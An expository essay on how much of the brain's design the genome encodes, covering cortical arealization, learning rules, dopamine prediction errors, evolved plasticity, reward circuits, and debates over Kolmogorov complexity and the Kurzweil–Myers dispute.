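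Developmental biologists have two hypotheses about how areas of the cortex become different. In Pasko Rakic's protomap hypothesis, the dividing cells that produce the cortex already contain a map, which they pass on to the neurons they generate. In the protocortex hypothesis, the neurons begin as a uniform sheet, and fibres arriving from the thalamus give each area its identity. Much of the early evidence that input matters came from cutting or damaging sensory nerves, and *Fate and freedom in developing neocortical circuits* warns that the injury itself may have caused some of the changes.

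Most researchers now combine the two. According to *Mapping arealisation of the visual cortex of non-primate species*, gene activity within the cortex first sets up the areas, and fibres from the thalamus later refine their borders and determine their functions. *Bilateral enucleation alters gene expression and intraneocortical connections in the mouse* describes a similar consensus.

Recent data from human fetuses show both processes. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* found a partial protomap at the front and back ends of the cortex in the second trimester. Elsewhere, the genes that distinguished areas varied by cell type and changed quickly.

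In *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025) measured gene activity in more than 18 million cells still in place in the tissue. Across most of the cortex, the mixture of neuron types changed gradually from front to back, but there was a sharp border between the primary visual cortex and the secondary area next to it. This border appeared between 18 and 20 weeks of gestation. The primary area contained types of neuron found nowhere else in the cortex.

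The dividing cells and migrating neurons showed no such border, so the neurons must become different after they reach their places, which is hard to explain with a protomap alone. Fibres from the thalamus arrive between weeks 12 and 14, and Qian and colleagues suggest that these fibres, and the spontaneous activity they carry, may create the border. At 20 weeks, neurons in the middle of the primary visual cortex were also forming synapses earlier than neighbouring neurons.

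A fetus's eyes open only at about 26 weeks, so at 20 weeks it has seen nothing. Cortical areas can therefore acquire distinct cells and begin to wire themselves differently before any visual experience, even if neural activity helps. This favours Zador's view that the cortex has much inherited structure. It doesn't contradict Cannell, who allows for an inherited rough architecture, but it suggests that this architecture is more detailed than "rough" implies. Qian and colleagues found the same border in macaques but not in mice or ferrets, so the rewired ferrets may be an imperfect guide to human visual cortex.

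Both hypotheses are compatible with a small genome, because chemical gradients have short descriptions and can either lay out a map or guide fibres from the thalamus.

### Behaviour at birth and knowledge in adulthood

The strongest evidence for Zador's reading is that some animals can do useful things at birth. Byrnes attributes such abilities to the brainstem and hypothalamus. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to another that makes them run. In his view, a newborn's cortex does nothing useful until it has learned.

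A cortical circuit that worked without any chance to learn would be evidence against Byrnes's view. One critic suggested the visual cortex, where neurons are already selective for the angle of a line in animals that have never opened their eyes. Byrnes asked whether this still happens without retinal waves, bursts of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. The critic answered that blocking the waves disrupts the visual cortex considerably.

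Part of this disagreement is about what "learned" means. If the waves train the cortex, Byrnes would call the result learned, because a learning algorithm produced it. Zador would call it innate, because he restricts learning to what an animal gets from experience.

Zador explains the evidence for learning by distinguishing an innate scaffold from its learned contents. Rats have place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. A young rat forms a map from these cells the first time it explores outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but the rat has to learn each map. People may likewise inherit circuitry for recognising faces and then learn which faces belong to whom.

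He adds that no learner can do well on every possible kind of data, so even a very general one must favour some conclusions over others. Byrnes agrees, and thinks this is compatible with learning from scratch. He gives the example of a convolutional network, whose architecture suits images even while its weights are random.

The two sides also measure different things. With faces, for example, many of the mechanisms are innate even though nearly all the stored bits are learned. Zador mostly describes what animals of many species can do, while Cannell counts the contents of an adult human brain. Zador himself calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning.

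The psychologist who debated Cannell asked where universal learning begins, given that a bumblebee with a million neurons presumably lacks it and a human supposedly has it. Cannell replied that there is no threshold, and that learning within a lifetime matters more relative to evolution as brains get larger and lives get longer. He could therefore agree with Zador about how much of a spider's behavior is learned and still disagree with him about humans.

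## What would a compact inherited design contain?

Zador and Byrnes disagree about how much of the brain is learned, but both assume that the genome supplies something for learning to work with. It could supply rules for changing connections, an architecture in which those rules operate, rewards that direct learning, and a schedule that controls what the brain experiences and when. Each of these can have a short description, but nobody has measured how many bytes of DNA any of them takes.

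### Learning rules

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Timing also matters, as a synapse typically strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles* explains that a third signal can affect the size and direction of the change. Where the cortex connects to the striatum, this signal is dopamine.

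A learning rule that uses only the signals reaching each synapse takes little space to specify, because every synapse can follow the same rule. If the rule has five adjustable numbers of 32 bits each, those numbers take 160 bits in total, whether the rule applies to a thousand synapses or 10¹⁴.

#### Dopamine as an error signal

Dopamine may tell the brain how far a reward differed from what it expected. The idea comes from temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate V of the future reward to expect in each situation. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates the error

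δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

and adjusts V(s) in the direction of δ. The number γ is at most one, and a lower value makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1, and let γ be 1. At first the juice is a surprise, so the error δ is 1 when it arrives. After training, V is 1 once the light is on. δ is now 1 when the light appears, because the monkey can't predict the light, and 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice doesn't arrive, δ is −1.

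Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported this pattern in the dopamine neurons of macaques in 1997. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 percent of the recorded neurons behaved this way. Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. Normally, a rat that already expects food after one cue learns nothing about a second cue presented with it. When researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons, rats did learn about the second cue.

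Other findings don't fit the equation. Some dopamine neurons track movement, and others respond when a reward changes in kind but not in value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in rats as they learned to associate neutral cues with each other, without any reward. Dopamine release still tracked the rats' prediction errors. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, describe another dopamine signal that tracks errors in predicting actions.

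A single neuron may also use more than one learning rule. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* describes experiments in which researchers watched individual synapses while mice learned a new behaviour. Synapses on different parts of the same neuron followed different rules. The inherited set of rules is therefore longer than one equation, but it could still be short if many of the rules are variations on comparing what happened with what was predicted.

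#### Evolving the rules

Artificial networks can show how much a learning rule achieves when little else is inherited. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved rules for networks that began every trial with random weights. At each time step, the weight between neurons i and j changed by

Δw = η × (A × oᵢ × oⱼ + B × oᵢ + C × oⱼ + D),

where oᵢ and oⱼ are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. An evolutionary algorithm set the five numbers η, A, B, C and D separately for every connection. The networks received no reward signal during a trial, only input from their senses.

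In a car-racing game, these networks scored 872 on average, compared with 711 for networks with evolved fixed weights. The researchers also evolved the rules on two versions of a simulated four-legged robot's body, then tested them on a third. The table shows how far the best robots walked.

| Robot's body | Evolved learning rules | Evolved fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| undamaged | 1,051 | 1,604 |
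| right front leg damaged | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| left front leg damaged (new) | 452 | 68 |

The fixed weights worked better on familiar bodies and failed on the new one. The evolved rules turned random weights into useful ones within 30 to 80 time steps.

However, these rules take up more space than the weights they replace. The robot's network has 12,288 connections, and the rules need five numbers for each, or 61,440 in total. Palm and colleagues pointed out that with so many numbers, each rule might encode the specific behaviour of one connection instead of a general way to learn. In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots (2025)*, optimised rules made a walking robot's weights change in a repeating cycle. These changing weights seem to help drive the gait rather than store something the robot has learned.

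Palm and colleagues repeated the robot experiment with a new test, in which the robots' front legs were 50 percent longer than normal. Robots with evolved rules walked 364 units, and those with fixed weights walked 202. Robots whose networks had fixed weights but also a short-term memory walked 314. These differences are uncertain because results varied widely between trials, but they suggest that a network may be able to adapt without changing its weights.

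Merging similar rules makes the design smaller. In *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules (2021)*, Pedersen and Risi reduced the robot's 12,288 rules to 384, which cut the number of parameters from 61,440 to 1,920 and made the robot slightly more robust. This 32-fold reduction does not count the table that assigns a rule to each connection. At 32 bits per number, the 384 rules take about 61,000 bits. Picking one rule out of 384 takes 8.6 bits, so the table takes about 105,000 bits. With the table included, the description is about 12 times shorter than the original. A brain could avoid storing most of this table by assigning rules to types of cell.

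Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, tested a much shorter learning rule with two adjustable numbers. They grew 50,000 networks from random 54-number genomes, using the same simulated chemicals as MorphoNAS, and had each network try to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. About 95 percent performed poorly, and the learning rule hardly helped them. Among networks that already balanced the pole for 350 to 450 steps, 93 percent improved when the researchers used the rule's best setting for each network, with an average gain of 61 steps.

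The best setting depended on the network, and using one setting for all of them lost 52 to 100 percent of the possible gain. In most of the competent networks, the most useful rule was the opposite of Hebb's: it weakened connections between neurons that were active together. A short learning rule can therefore be valuable, but these results suggest it has to suit the structure of the network.

### Architecture

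An architecture specifies which parts a network has and how they connect, but not the exact strengths of the connections. In a brain, it includes layers, areas, long-range connections and cell types. Gradients and cell lineages can produce much of this from short descriptions, as they do in worms and flies.

Architecture can also determine what a learning rule can do. In the cerebellum, each Purkinje cell receives one powerful fibre from the brainstem and more than 100,000 weak connections from granule cells. According to a long-standing theory, the powerful fibre carries an error signal that adjusts the weak connections. If so, a genome that specifies this pattern once, for one type of cell, gives every Purkinje cell its own error signal.

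*Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity (2026)* reverses Najarro and Risi's approach by keeping standard learning rules fixed and evolving the network's structure. It uses reward to control when connections change. Its results suggest that evolution can find structures that work well with simple rules, so the rules may not have to evolve.

Gaier and Ha (2019) removed learning entirely in an older experiment, *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*. They searched for network structures that work when every connection has the same weight, whatever that weight is. They started with almost no connections, then repeatedly added neurons and connections or changed how a neuron responds to its input. They tested each structure with six different shared weights and, when structures performed equally well, usually preferred the simpler ones.

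The table gives average scores on three control tasks. The ordinary networks have structures that people designed.

| Network and weights | Swing up a pole | Two-legged walking | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one random weight throughout | 7 | −107 | −85 |
| Evolved, every weight random | 57 | −46 | −69 |
| Evolved, one random weight throughout | 515 | 51 | 375 |
| Evolved, best single weight | 723 | 261 | 608 |
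| Evolved, every weight trained | 932 | 332 | 893 |

The evolved structures could swing up and balance the pole, walk inefficiently, and drive while cutting corners. On handwritten digits, the method reached about 92 percent accuracy without training any weights. Structure alone can therefore provide a good deal of innate skill, and the networks still did well after training.

The second row of results shows that the structures stopped working when each connection had its own random weight, because they depend on connections having consistent signs. In a brain, the genome could supply consistent signs by making some cell types excitatory and others inhibitory. In the racing task, a separate, pretrained vision network reduced each image to 16 numbers, so the evolved structure had to encode only how to drive.

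### Rewards and drives

A learning rule that follows reward needs a way to determine what counts as rewarding. Evolution selected rules that made Najarro and Risi's robots walk, but the robots never observed a reward. Palm and colleagues note that such an agent can't adapt if its goal changes during its lifetime.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem monitors the body and the senses, triggers reflexes, and sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* summarises his view that the steering subsystem is the ultimate source of all human motives, including concern for other people.

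There is good evidence that ancient circuits supply some drives. Activating a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus makes a well-fed mouse eat within minutes. Dudhabhate and Costa cite a study in which making a particular reward less desirable immediately reduced the dopamine response to it, as expected if reward depends on the animal's current needs. It is much less clear that similar circuits account for motives such as fairness or curiosity about mathematics.

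Machine learning has an equivalent in the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Language models mostly begin with one simple loss, which measures how well they predict the next piece of text. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks the brain uses many. In his essay for Asterisk, he says he proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many specific loss functions to train different parts of the cortex. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025, he compared them to "a lot of Python code" that gives each part of the brain its own curriculum, with different losses switching on at different stages of development.

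A genome can encode knowledge efficiently as rewards. "Sweet food is good" takes far less space than instructions for finding sweet food in every habitat, and the animal can learn how to find it. But a simple reward can produce unintended behaviour. Shuvaev and colleagues, for example, saw simulated animals tumble forward to earn a high score. Correcting such failures might take many more rewards and restrictions, each of which would lengthen the inherited description.

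#### What the cell-type atlases count

If evolution put much of its design into the steering subsystem, the cells there might be unusually varied. Two large atlases make it possible to check this by grouping individual cells into clusters with similar gene activity.

Siletti and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain*, examined more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the human brain. They found 461 clusters, which they divided into 3,313 smaller ones. Neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain were especially diverse. Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, found 5,322 clusters in mice. The upper part of the mouse brain, which includes the cortex, had fewer types of neuron than the lower part, which includes the hypothalamus, but its types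 differed more from one another.

Marblestone argues that the greater variety of cell types in the steering subsystem supports Byrnes's division. A general learning circuit can repeat a few cell types many times, whereas a reflex connecting a specific detector to a specific response may need cells with their own molecular labels. On this view, the number of cell types roughly indicates how much separate wiring the genome specifies.

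The atlases are consistent with this explanation but don't strongly favor it over others. The brainstem also controls breathing, posture, heartbeat and vomiting, so its many cell types need not have anything to do with rewards. Siletti and colleagues found that their clusters reflected where cells originate in the embryo, and some of the variety may be left over from development. The number of clusters also depends on how finely researchers divide the cells.

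The number of bytes needed to describe the brain's cell types depends on how much the types differ, as well as how many there are. A type that differs from another in a single genetic switch adds little to the description. Yao found that the lower brain's many types are closely related, which suggests that each may add only a little. The upper brain's fewer, more distinct types could each take more information.

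### Curricula

The genome can also influence what a brain learns by controlling its early input. Retinal waves, which occur before the eyes open, are the clearest example. They give the visual system input in which nearby retinal cells are active at similar times, as they are when the eyes view real images.

The waves may also prepare animals for movement. *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow* (Ge et al., 2021) describes a period in newborn mice when the waves mostly travel in the direction that images will move across the retina when the mouse walks forward. When the researchers disrupted this direction, neurons in the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain, developed abnormal responses to motion.

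A wave generator has a short description because a few kinds of cell that excite their neighbours can produce endless training examples. The genome has to specify the generator and a way to learn from its waves, but not the individual patterns. Some visual circuits don't need this training. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert raised zebrafish in a drug that blocked neural spikes, and the fish could still follow a moving pattern once the drug wore off.

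Artificial networks can benefit from similar training. *ReWaRD* (Cappell et al., 2023) trained image networks on simulated retinal waves before showing them photographs. The networks developed features like those of neurons in the primary visual cortex, and the early training helped them about as much as a standard method of pretraining. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (Baradad et al., 2021) trained networks on images made by simple random processes, and they learned useful visual features. The images worked best when they varied a lot and shared some statistical structure with real ones. Both experiments show that a small program can generate data from which a network learns something useful about real images, though neither shows that a brain needs retinal waves.

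#### Timing

In a critical period, experience has a large and lasting effect that it won't have later. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel closed one eye of young kittens for several weeks. After the eye reopened, few neurons in the visual cortex responded to it. Closing an adult cat's eye had little effect. The timing depends partly on inhibitory neurons. Mice that make too little of these neurons' signaling chemical don't begin their critical period on time, but a drug that strengthens the signal can start it. A small change in one kind of cell can therefore alter when a large area learns.

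In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille and colleagues (2019) trained image networks on blurred pictures and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never fully recovered, although nobody had programmed them to lose flexibility. A critical period can thus be a side effect of learning, so finding one in an animal doesn't prove that the genome specifies it.

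Starting with blurry images can also help a visual system learn. Human newborns have blurry vision. Vogelsang and colleagues (2018) found in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* that networks trained on blurred faces and then sharp ones recognised faces over a wider range of blur than networks trained only on sharp faces. Babies may see poorly simply because their eyes are immature, but the blur could still improve what they learn.

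The schedule itself can be short enough to state in one sentence. Hamidi and colleagues added a module and a harder problem after each success. All of their networks followed this schedule, so the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed.

### Attaching a reward to a learned concept

A reward for sugar is easy to build in, because the tongue has sugar receptors and their nerves end in predictable places. A reward for helping another person is harder to build in. If the cortex learns from scratch, the neurons that represent "another person" acquire that role through experience and may differ between individuals, so the genome can't contain a list of them.

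The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made this argument in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He compared the problem to finding the concept of a tree inside a trained artificial network, which is hard even for researchers who can read every weight. Researchers have since got better at finding such concepts, but they do it by examining the trained network, whereas a genome would have to specify where a concept will form before the brain has learned anything. Turner concluded that evolution can't directly wire, for example, a fear of death to the learned concept of death, and that the same must be true of many human values and biases.

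Byrnes's account suggests an indirect way to do it. Fear of spiders is a convenient example:

1. An inherited circuit in the brainstem responds to a crude cue, such as a small dark shape that scuttles.
2. The circuit makes the person flinch. It also sends a training signal to a part of the learning subsystem.
3. That part receives input from much of the cortex and learns to predict the signal.
4. Once the cortex has a concept of spiders, activity in the neurons that represent it becomes a good predictor.
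5. The concept can then cause fear without the cue, as when someone says, "There's a spider on your back."

A simple error-correcting rule is enough for the third step. Let xₖ be the activity of cortical neuron k, and let h be 1 when the crude detector responds and 0 when it doesn't. The prediction is p = Σ wₖ × xₖ, and each weight changes by

Δwₖ = η × (h − p) × xₖ.

This has the same form as the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which Dudhabhate and Costa describe as a forerunner of temporal-difference learning. The genome has to specify the detector, where the prediction forms, and the rule, but not which cortical neurons will represent spiders, because learning finds them.

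Under this rule, the word "spider" should stop causing fear if people keep talking about spiders when none is present, because h is 0 each time and the weights fall. To solve this problem, Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem sometimes accepts the prediction instead of correcting it. The inherited circuit must then determine when its detector is reliable enough to overrule what the brain has learned, which makes the design longer.

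In young birds, a crude cue leads to a specific attachment. Chicks prefer to approach objects with something like a head and neck, and they learn the features of the particular object they follow, normally their mother. Konrad Lorenz's goslings followed him instead because he was the moving thing they saw after hatching. We would expect such mistakes if the inherited part specifies only a rough cue and a time to learn.

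It's still uncertain how much of a face detector primates inherit, even though faces are one of the simplest cues the theory could use. Zador cites monkeys that had never seen a face but preferred faces when they first saw them. Arcaro and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, found no such preference in monkeys they had raised without faces, and these monkeys didn't develop the usual face-selective areas in the cortex. Human newborns, however, do tend to follow face-like patterns with their eyes.

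This reply only partly answers Turner's argument. He accepts that the genome can specify simple reward circuits and that values develop from them through learning. The disagreement is over how reliably such circuits can produce a particular value. A crude spider detector works well if spiders are the main thing that sets it off, but no obvious sight, sound or smell reliably indicates guilt, a broken promise or an unfair share. Byrnes has suggested that the steering subsystem could use brief, involuntary echoes of other people's feelings as a cue for social emotions, but nobody has found a complete circuit that works this way.

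### Which ingredient takes the most space?

A rough estimate of the scale treats each of the 5,322 mouse clusters as a type of neuron, although some are other kinds of cell.

| Possible part of the design | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rules | five 32-bit numbers for each type | 106 KB |
| Learning rules | five 32-bit numbers for each pair of types | 566 MB |
| Wiring between types | twenty target types listed for each type | 165 KB |
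| Wiring between types | one bit for every pair of types | 3.5 MB |
| Schedule | one of 1,024 start times for each type | 7 KB |

A separate learning rule for every pair of cell types would not fit in the functional part of the genome, so many pairs must share a rule or have none. Everything else in the table would fit. The table leaves out the instructions for creating each cell type and guiding its fibres to their targets, which could be longer than all the entries that fit.

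The steering subsystem and its wiring probably take up the most space. A reflex such as vomiting needs its own detectors and its own sequence of muscle contractions, and few of these details can be reused for another reflex. Byrnes also argues that the learning algorithm is comparatively simple. People can learn to design rocket engines, which are unlike anything in their evolutionary past. An algorithm that can do this must rely on very general assumptions, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things, and he doubts that it would need to be intricate.

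The evidence for this ranking is weak. Exploiting general assumptions quickly, with little energy and few examples, could still require a complicated algorithm, and the mouse experiments have found more than one learning rule in a single neuron. The cell-type atlases show where the variety is but not what it is for. The ranking also depends on how one defines the categories. A reward circuit is made of cell types and connections, so the bytes that specify it could also count as architecture.

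## Does a byte count mean anything without the machinery that reads the genome?

Tetris fits in a 6.5-kilobyte file. *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* uses this figure to measure the game's complexity, but a commenter objected that it leaves out the operating system and hardware. Someone could shrink Tetris to zero bytes by building a system that runs the game whenever it opens an empty file.

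The same objection applies to byte counts for the genome. DNA needs an interpreter to turn its code into a product, and that interpreter is the cell, the body around it and the laws of chemistry. If the interpreter holds much of the design, a small genome doesn't imply a simple brain.

### The invariance theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the computer U that runs the program and on the computer's language, so mathematicians write it as K_U(x). For example, solving a set of linear equations takes one line in Octave, a language for numerical work, but many lines in plain Basic.

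The invariance theorem limits how much this choice can matter. Let U be a universal machine, which can run any computation if it has the right program, and let V be any other machine. Someone can write a program that makes U imitate V. Putting this program in front of V's shortest program for x makes U output x, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of the imitation program. It depends on U and V but not on x. If V is also universal, the same argument works in reverse, and the two complexities can never differ by more than a fixed amount. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies this to the languages LISP and Python, and adds that the constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough strings.

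The description of a brain may be too short for the constant c to be negligible. If c is a megabyte, the choice of machine will barely affect the description length of an object that needs a terabyte, but it could completely change that of an object that needs ten kilobytes. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) warns that c can be arbitrarily large in practice. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to make any chosen string look simple by building a machine that outputs it when given one very short program. The machine otherwise works normally and is still universal.

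*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the theory's founders, expected description lengths on "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Nobody has found a definition of "reasonable" that settles which machines qualify. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried treating a computer as unnatural if other computers find it hard to emulate. He imagined computers emulating each other at random and asked how often each would appear in the long run. He proved that no stable frequencies exist for the set of all computers, and he suspects that every other attempt to remove the constant difference between machines must also fail.

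For the genome, V is a fertilised egg in a womb and U is an ordinary computer. The egg doesn't have to be universal. If a computer can imitate it, some computer program for growing a brain is no longer than the genome plus c, leaving aside chance and experience. The genome's length here has to include all the functional DNA, because a cell can't run on only the DNA used for the brain. The table uses the high estimate of that length, 83 megabytes.

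| Length of the imitation program | Upper limit on the whole program |
|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 83 MB |
| 10 MB | 93 MB |
| 1 GB | about 1.1 GB |
| 1 TB | about 1 TB |

Nobody knows which row is right. Another commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* said they would be surprised if the constant exceeded 1 to 10 megabytes of C code, but gave no calculation.

### The dispute between Kurzweil and Myers

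In a talk in August 2010, Ray Kurzweil argued that the brain's design is of manageable length. He started with 800 million bytes for the genome, compressed them to 50 million, and assigned half to the brain. He equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski reportedly agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers replied that the brain's design is not in the genome at all. The genome contains molecular tools and some logic for switching them on and off, and the brain emerges as billions of cells respond to each other and their surroundings. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote, and he regarded the whole course of development as the program.

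Myers's first example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps control cell growth. He estimated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes. But its effects depend on several other proteins, and biologists discovered them by experiment rather than from its sequence. Myers correctly predicted that in 2020 it would still be impossible to work out everything an unknown protein does from its sequence alone.

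Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain by decoding the genome. He was replying to people who thought a system comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain is highly repetitive. By his count, a module made of four types of neuron is repeated about ten billion times in the cerebellum, and a more complex one about a billion times in the cortex.

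In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) objected that similar neurons differ in important ways that the genome doesn't specify. He also argued that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of what grows from it, because later interactions keep adding information. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel chip and concludes that Microsoft Word must be simple.

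This last argument is only partly right. If a process follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, its starting point, rules and number of steps fully specify its result. A step count of a million takes about 20 bits to state. Interactions between cells can make the result very hard to predict, but only chance or outside input can add information beyond that. Programmers supplied the information that Word contains and the chip lacks.

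In his essay for Edge, Kurzweil had already allowed for both sources, describing inherited processes that begin with random wiring and organise themselves as a person encounters the world. He and Myers therefore agreed that an adult brain holds far more information than the genome. Myers's objection about the rules was stronger, because any full description of how a brain grows includes the behaviour of proteins and cells, which Kurzweil's 25 million bytes left out.

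### How much of the interpreter is in the genome?

Kurzweil's defenders reply that the byte count leaves out little, because the laws of physics take few bytes to describe and the genome itself encodes most of the egg's structure. As a thought experiment, one of them asked how many bytes we would have to send to aliens for them to grow a human.

The aliens would already know physics and chemistry, which are the same everywhere. They would need the genome, plus instructions for building the first cell and something like a womb. The proposer guessed that these instructions would take at most a few hundred megabytes.

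Some of them would be tiny. The genetic code assigns each of 64 triplets of bases one of 20 amino acids or "stop", so describing it takes 64 × log₂ 21 ≈ 281 bits, or 35 bytes. The contents of the egg would take more. Suppose it has 20,000 kinds of molecule and 20 compartments, and the message uses eight bits for the amount of each kind in each compartment. That comes to 400 kilobytes. The shapes of the membranes and the cell's internal scaffolding would add an unknown amount. The message could leave out the exact position of every atom, because eggs develop even though no two match that closely.

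Much of this information is also in the genome. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) observe in *The Genomic Code* that a fertilised egg starts with proteins that read its DNA and with chemical packaging that exposes some stretches and hides others. The previous generation's genome directed the making of both. This is rather like a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) written in the language it translates. The aliens would need a working cell to start the cycle, but later generations would make their own.

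An experiment published in 2010 supports this view. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterial genome of 1.08 million base pairs from a sequence stored on a computer and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell's descendants had the characteristics of the new genome's species, not those of the host. But the host had to be a close enough relative to read the new DNA, and lizard DNA in a human egg would almost certainly not produce a lizard.

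A compiler can also pass on a feature that its source code lacks. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how each version of a compiler could insert a hidden feature into the next. Cells can do something similar. In 1965 Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn reported that when some rows of hairs on the single-celled *Paramecium* were reversed, its descendants inherited the change for hundreds of generations without any genetic change. An egg could therefore carry some design information that is not in its DNA. But a reversed row amounts to very few bits, and nobody has found a similar channel that carries megabytes about the brain.

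#### Could chemistry supply the design?

A machine rigged to output a chosen string contains that string, and chemistry would have to be rigged in a similar way to supply a large part of the brain's design. A commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* argued against this possibility using the game Minecraft, which generates a whole landscape from one number called a seed. The generator is complicated, but it isn't biased towards the arrangements of blocks a player wants, so if a useful arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, the player would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find it at a given spot.

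Protein folding is similar. It's hard to compute, but random DNA makes proteins that fold into useless shapes, so the useful design must come from the choice of DNA. Over billions of years, evolution has improved the cell's machinery for reading DNA, but mostly by changing genes, which the byte count already includes.

Another objector suggested that the constants of nature might hold information about brains in their distant decimal places. This is hard to rule out completely, but the same constants apply to octopuses, parrots and people, whose brains differ because their genomes differ.

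### Short code and long computations

Even if the interpreter has a short description, a computer may not be able to run it, because very small programs can require enormous computations. One example is the busy beaver, a kind of Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. Its size is its number of internal states. The busy beaver of a given size is the machine that runs for the most steps on a blank tape before stopping. The table covers machines that use two symbols.

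| States | Bits needed for the rules | Steps before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 |
| 4 | 35 | 107 |
| 5 | 46 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 58 | more than a tower of fifteen 10s |

A tower of three 10s, or 10 to the power 10¹⁰, is already a one followed by ten billion zeros. A machine with eight bytes of rules can therefore run longer than any real computer could and leave an output too large to store. A short program limits the information in its output, but not the output's size or the work needed to produce it.

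Growing a baby may also take far more computation than its short description suggests. A human egg has roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ atoms. Standard simulations of molecules advance by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time, so nine months take about 2.3 × 10²² steps. Even if the egg never grew and each atom needed only one operation per step, the total would be

7 × 10¹⁶ atoms × 2.3 × 10²² steps ≈ 1.6 × 10³⁹ operations.

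A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 50 trillion years for this calculation. The aliens could avoid it by making a real egg and letting the chemical reactions happen, but an AI developer has only the computer.

The relevant quantity for a developer is the length of the shortest program that finishes within some time limit t, written Kᵗ(x). It is never less than K(x) and can be much greater. Protein folding shows how code can grow when it has to be fast. The physics takes little space to state, but simulating it is too slow for most proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2020) predicts many protein structures in minutes using about 93 million learned numbers. At 32 bits each, these take up 372 megabytes, more than four times the high estimate for all the functional DNA in the human genome.

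However, an AI doesn't have to fold proteins. It only needs to match what neurons compute, and a much simpler program might do that. Kurzweil's defenders see no reason why intelligence should be easier to write in DNA than in computer code. They point out that a few lines of code can multiply huge numbers, which animals almost never do. This argument is a fair reason to use the genome's size as a first guess for c, but it doesn't limit c. Growing tissue gets chemical gradients and cell-to-cell contact without encoding the physics behind them, and it's unknown how many such features a program would have to replace.

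#### Can a program skip the growth?

Long computations sometimes have shortcuts. The five-state busy beaver takes 47 million steps to produce a tape that is almost entirely the pattern 001 repeated 4,095 times. A program that writes this pattern directly would finish in thousands of steps.

The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger doubts that brains have a shortcut of this kind. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, he argues that the genome does not describe the finished wiring. Each stage of growth creates the conditions in which the same genes have their next effects, so the only way to get from the genes to the wiring is to go through every stage. One of his examples is Rule 110, a procedure that turns one row of black and white squares into the next. Each square's new colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule takes only eight bits, but it can carry out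 any computation given a suitable first row. No general shortcut is known for predicting a distant row, so in practice one has to compute all the rows before it.

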